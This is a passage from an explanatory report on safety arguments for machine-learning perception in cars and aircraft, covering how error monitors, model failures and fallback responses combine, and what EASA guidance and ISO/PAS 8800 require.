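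The nine crashes cannot establish the system's detection rate, because the agency selected cases in which something had gone wrong. The count excludes drives on which the system warned the driver in time and no crash followed. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, so the count may be too low.

### The two claims in a safety argument

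A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hawkins and colleagues provide a template for the part that concerns the model in operation. It requires engineers to support two claims about the design:

1. The system monitors erroneous inputs, erroneous outputs and broken assumptions sufficiently.
2. The system's response to them is acceptable.

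Both claims refer to the erroneous behaviour log, so the argument must also show that the log is complete enough. For the first claim, engineers would need the monitor's measured detection rate for each entry in the log under each relevant condition, counting only alarms that came in time. Hawkins and colleagues require the monitoring to identify any behaviour that could violate a safety requirement. No error monitor described so far comes close to this standard, since even the better ones miss a substantial share of errors.

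For the second claim, the evidence must show that the response is sufficiently safe. Hawkins and colleagues mention redundant components and a restricted but safe mode of operation as possible responses. The system must then pass tests in realistic scenarios. Engineers can run these in a simulator, on a test track, or in a "shadow" deployment, in which the new system runs on real roads while an established one stays in control. If they use a simulator, they must also show that it represents the real system well enough. If a person is the fallback, the analysis must include automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

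A simple calculation shows why a system needs both claims. Suppose the model makes r errors per hour that last long enough to matter, the monitor catches a share d of them in time, and the response prevents harm in a share q of the caught cases. The number of errors per hour without protection is then

r(1 − dq)

With 36 such errors an hour, d = 80% and q = 90%, about 10 an hour remain. Even a perfect response would leave about 7. Most of these would be harmless because nobody is in the car's path, but this monitor still could not make up for such a poor detector. The safety argument would have to rely on a better detector, a second sensor or a lower speed.

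The template also includes the claim that the system's observed behaviour in operation continues to meet the safety requirements. A company can support this claim only by collecting data after release and labelling it well enough to recognise the relevant incidents. Engineers also have to repeat the whole deployment stage whenever they update the model.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

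It is tempting to multiply the model's error rate by the monitor's average miss rate. This is only correct if the two do not tend to fail on the same inputs. Let a(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x, and b(x) the probability that the monitor would miss the error. The share of undetected errors is the average of a(x)b(x) over all inputs:

average of a(x)b(x) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

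The covariance between the model's error rate and the monitor's miss rate is positive if inputs that are hard for the model are also hard for the monitor. Suppose that in 99% of frames the model is wrong 1% of the time and the monitor misses 10% of errors. In the other 1%, which are foggy, the model is wrong 60% of the time and the monitor misses 70% of errors. Multiplying the average error rate by the average miss rate gives undetected errors in 0.17% of frames. The true figure is 0.52%, about three times as high, and about four fifths of the undetected errors occur in fog.

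Such shared blind spots have several causes. A monitor that reads the same camera as the model loses its view in the same glare. A monitor that reads the model's internal states can only use the information the model has picked up, and in the runway study such a monitor missed nearly all errors under heavy noise. If the same people labelled the data for both, their oversights affect the monitor as well as the model. A monitor with a different sensor can make the covariance negative if it works best where the model is weakest, as with lidar at night.

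Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a condition under which engineers may multiply two probabilities after all. They consider two channels, either of which is enough to keep the system safe. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in operation. If p_B is the probability that B is not perfect, then

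probability that both fail on a random demand ≤ p_A × p_B

The second number is the probability that B's design has a flaw, not how often B fails. Whether B has such a flaw does not depend on the current demand. Once the two probabilities are fixed, a failure of A is therefore not evidence about whether B is flawed, and the probabilities can be multiplied. With p_A = 1 in 1,000 and p_B = 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. In practice, engineers are unsure of both numbers, and the uncertainties may be related. If one mistaken assumption would make both estimates too low, multiplying the two best guesses is again too optimistic.

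An error monitor for a perception model does not meet this condition. Tests have already shown that it misses errors, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound is no better than the model's own error rate. Engineers can claim credit only for the miss rate they have measured on the model's actual errors. A simple check, such as whether the aircraft is between 20 and 50 m above the ground, could meet the condition if its sensor data are also reliable. But even a perfect height check would protect only against leaving that range, and the detector in the air-taxi study still missed 13% of the mannequins when operating within all its limits.

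### What EASA and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) updated its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Torens and colleagues go through the objectives that concern monitoring. The system should be able to check that:

- the model's inputs stay within the specified range and distribution (objective EXP-05)
- its outputs stay within the specified performance limits (EXP-06)
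- its outputs reach the specified level of confidence (EXP-07)

The system should also record the data engineers need to explain its behaviour afterwards (EXP-09), and warn the user of unsafe conditions early enough for them to act (EXP-19). The air-taxi monitors address the first objective but not the second or third, because they check only flight data and images.

If these measures and the assurance of the training process leave too much risk, the guidance calls for an additional layer of protection. This layer could disable the model's output and switch to a recovery system, which could be conventional software or a pilot. The safety assessment must also cover this layer and establish that its parts are independent of one another. None of these objectives sets a minimum detection rate for a monitor. The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21, which describes how to switch from a complex function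 to a recovery function, likewise leaves designers to decide when to switch. EASA and the standards bodies are still developing their rules, so an applicant should check the 2024 objectives against the latest text.

For cars, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It applies the ideas of two older standards to AI components. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but not well enough. Manufacturers derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, choose architectural measures to meet them, and support the result with an assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers measures during operation, so the manufacturer remains responsible for checking the component after the car is sold.
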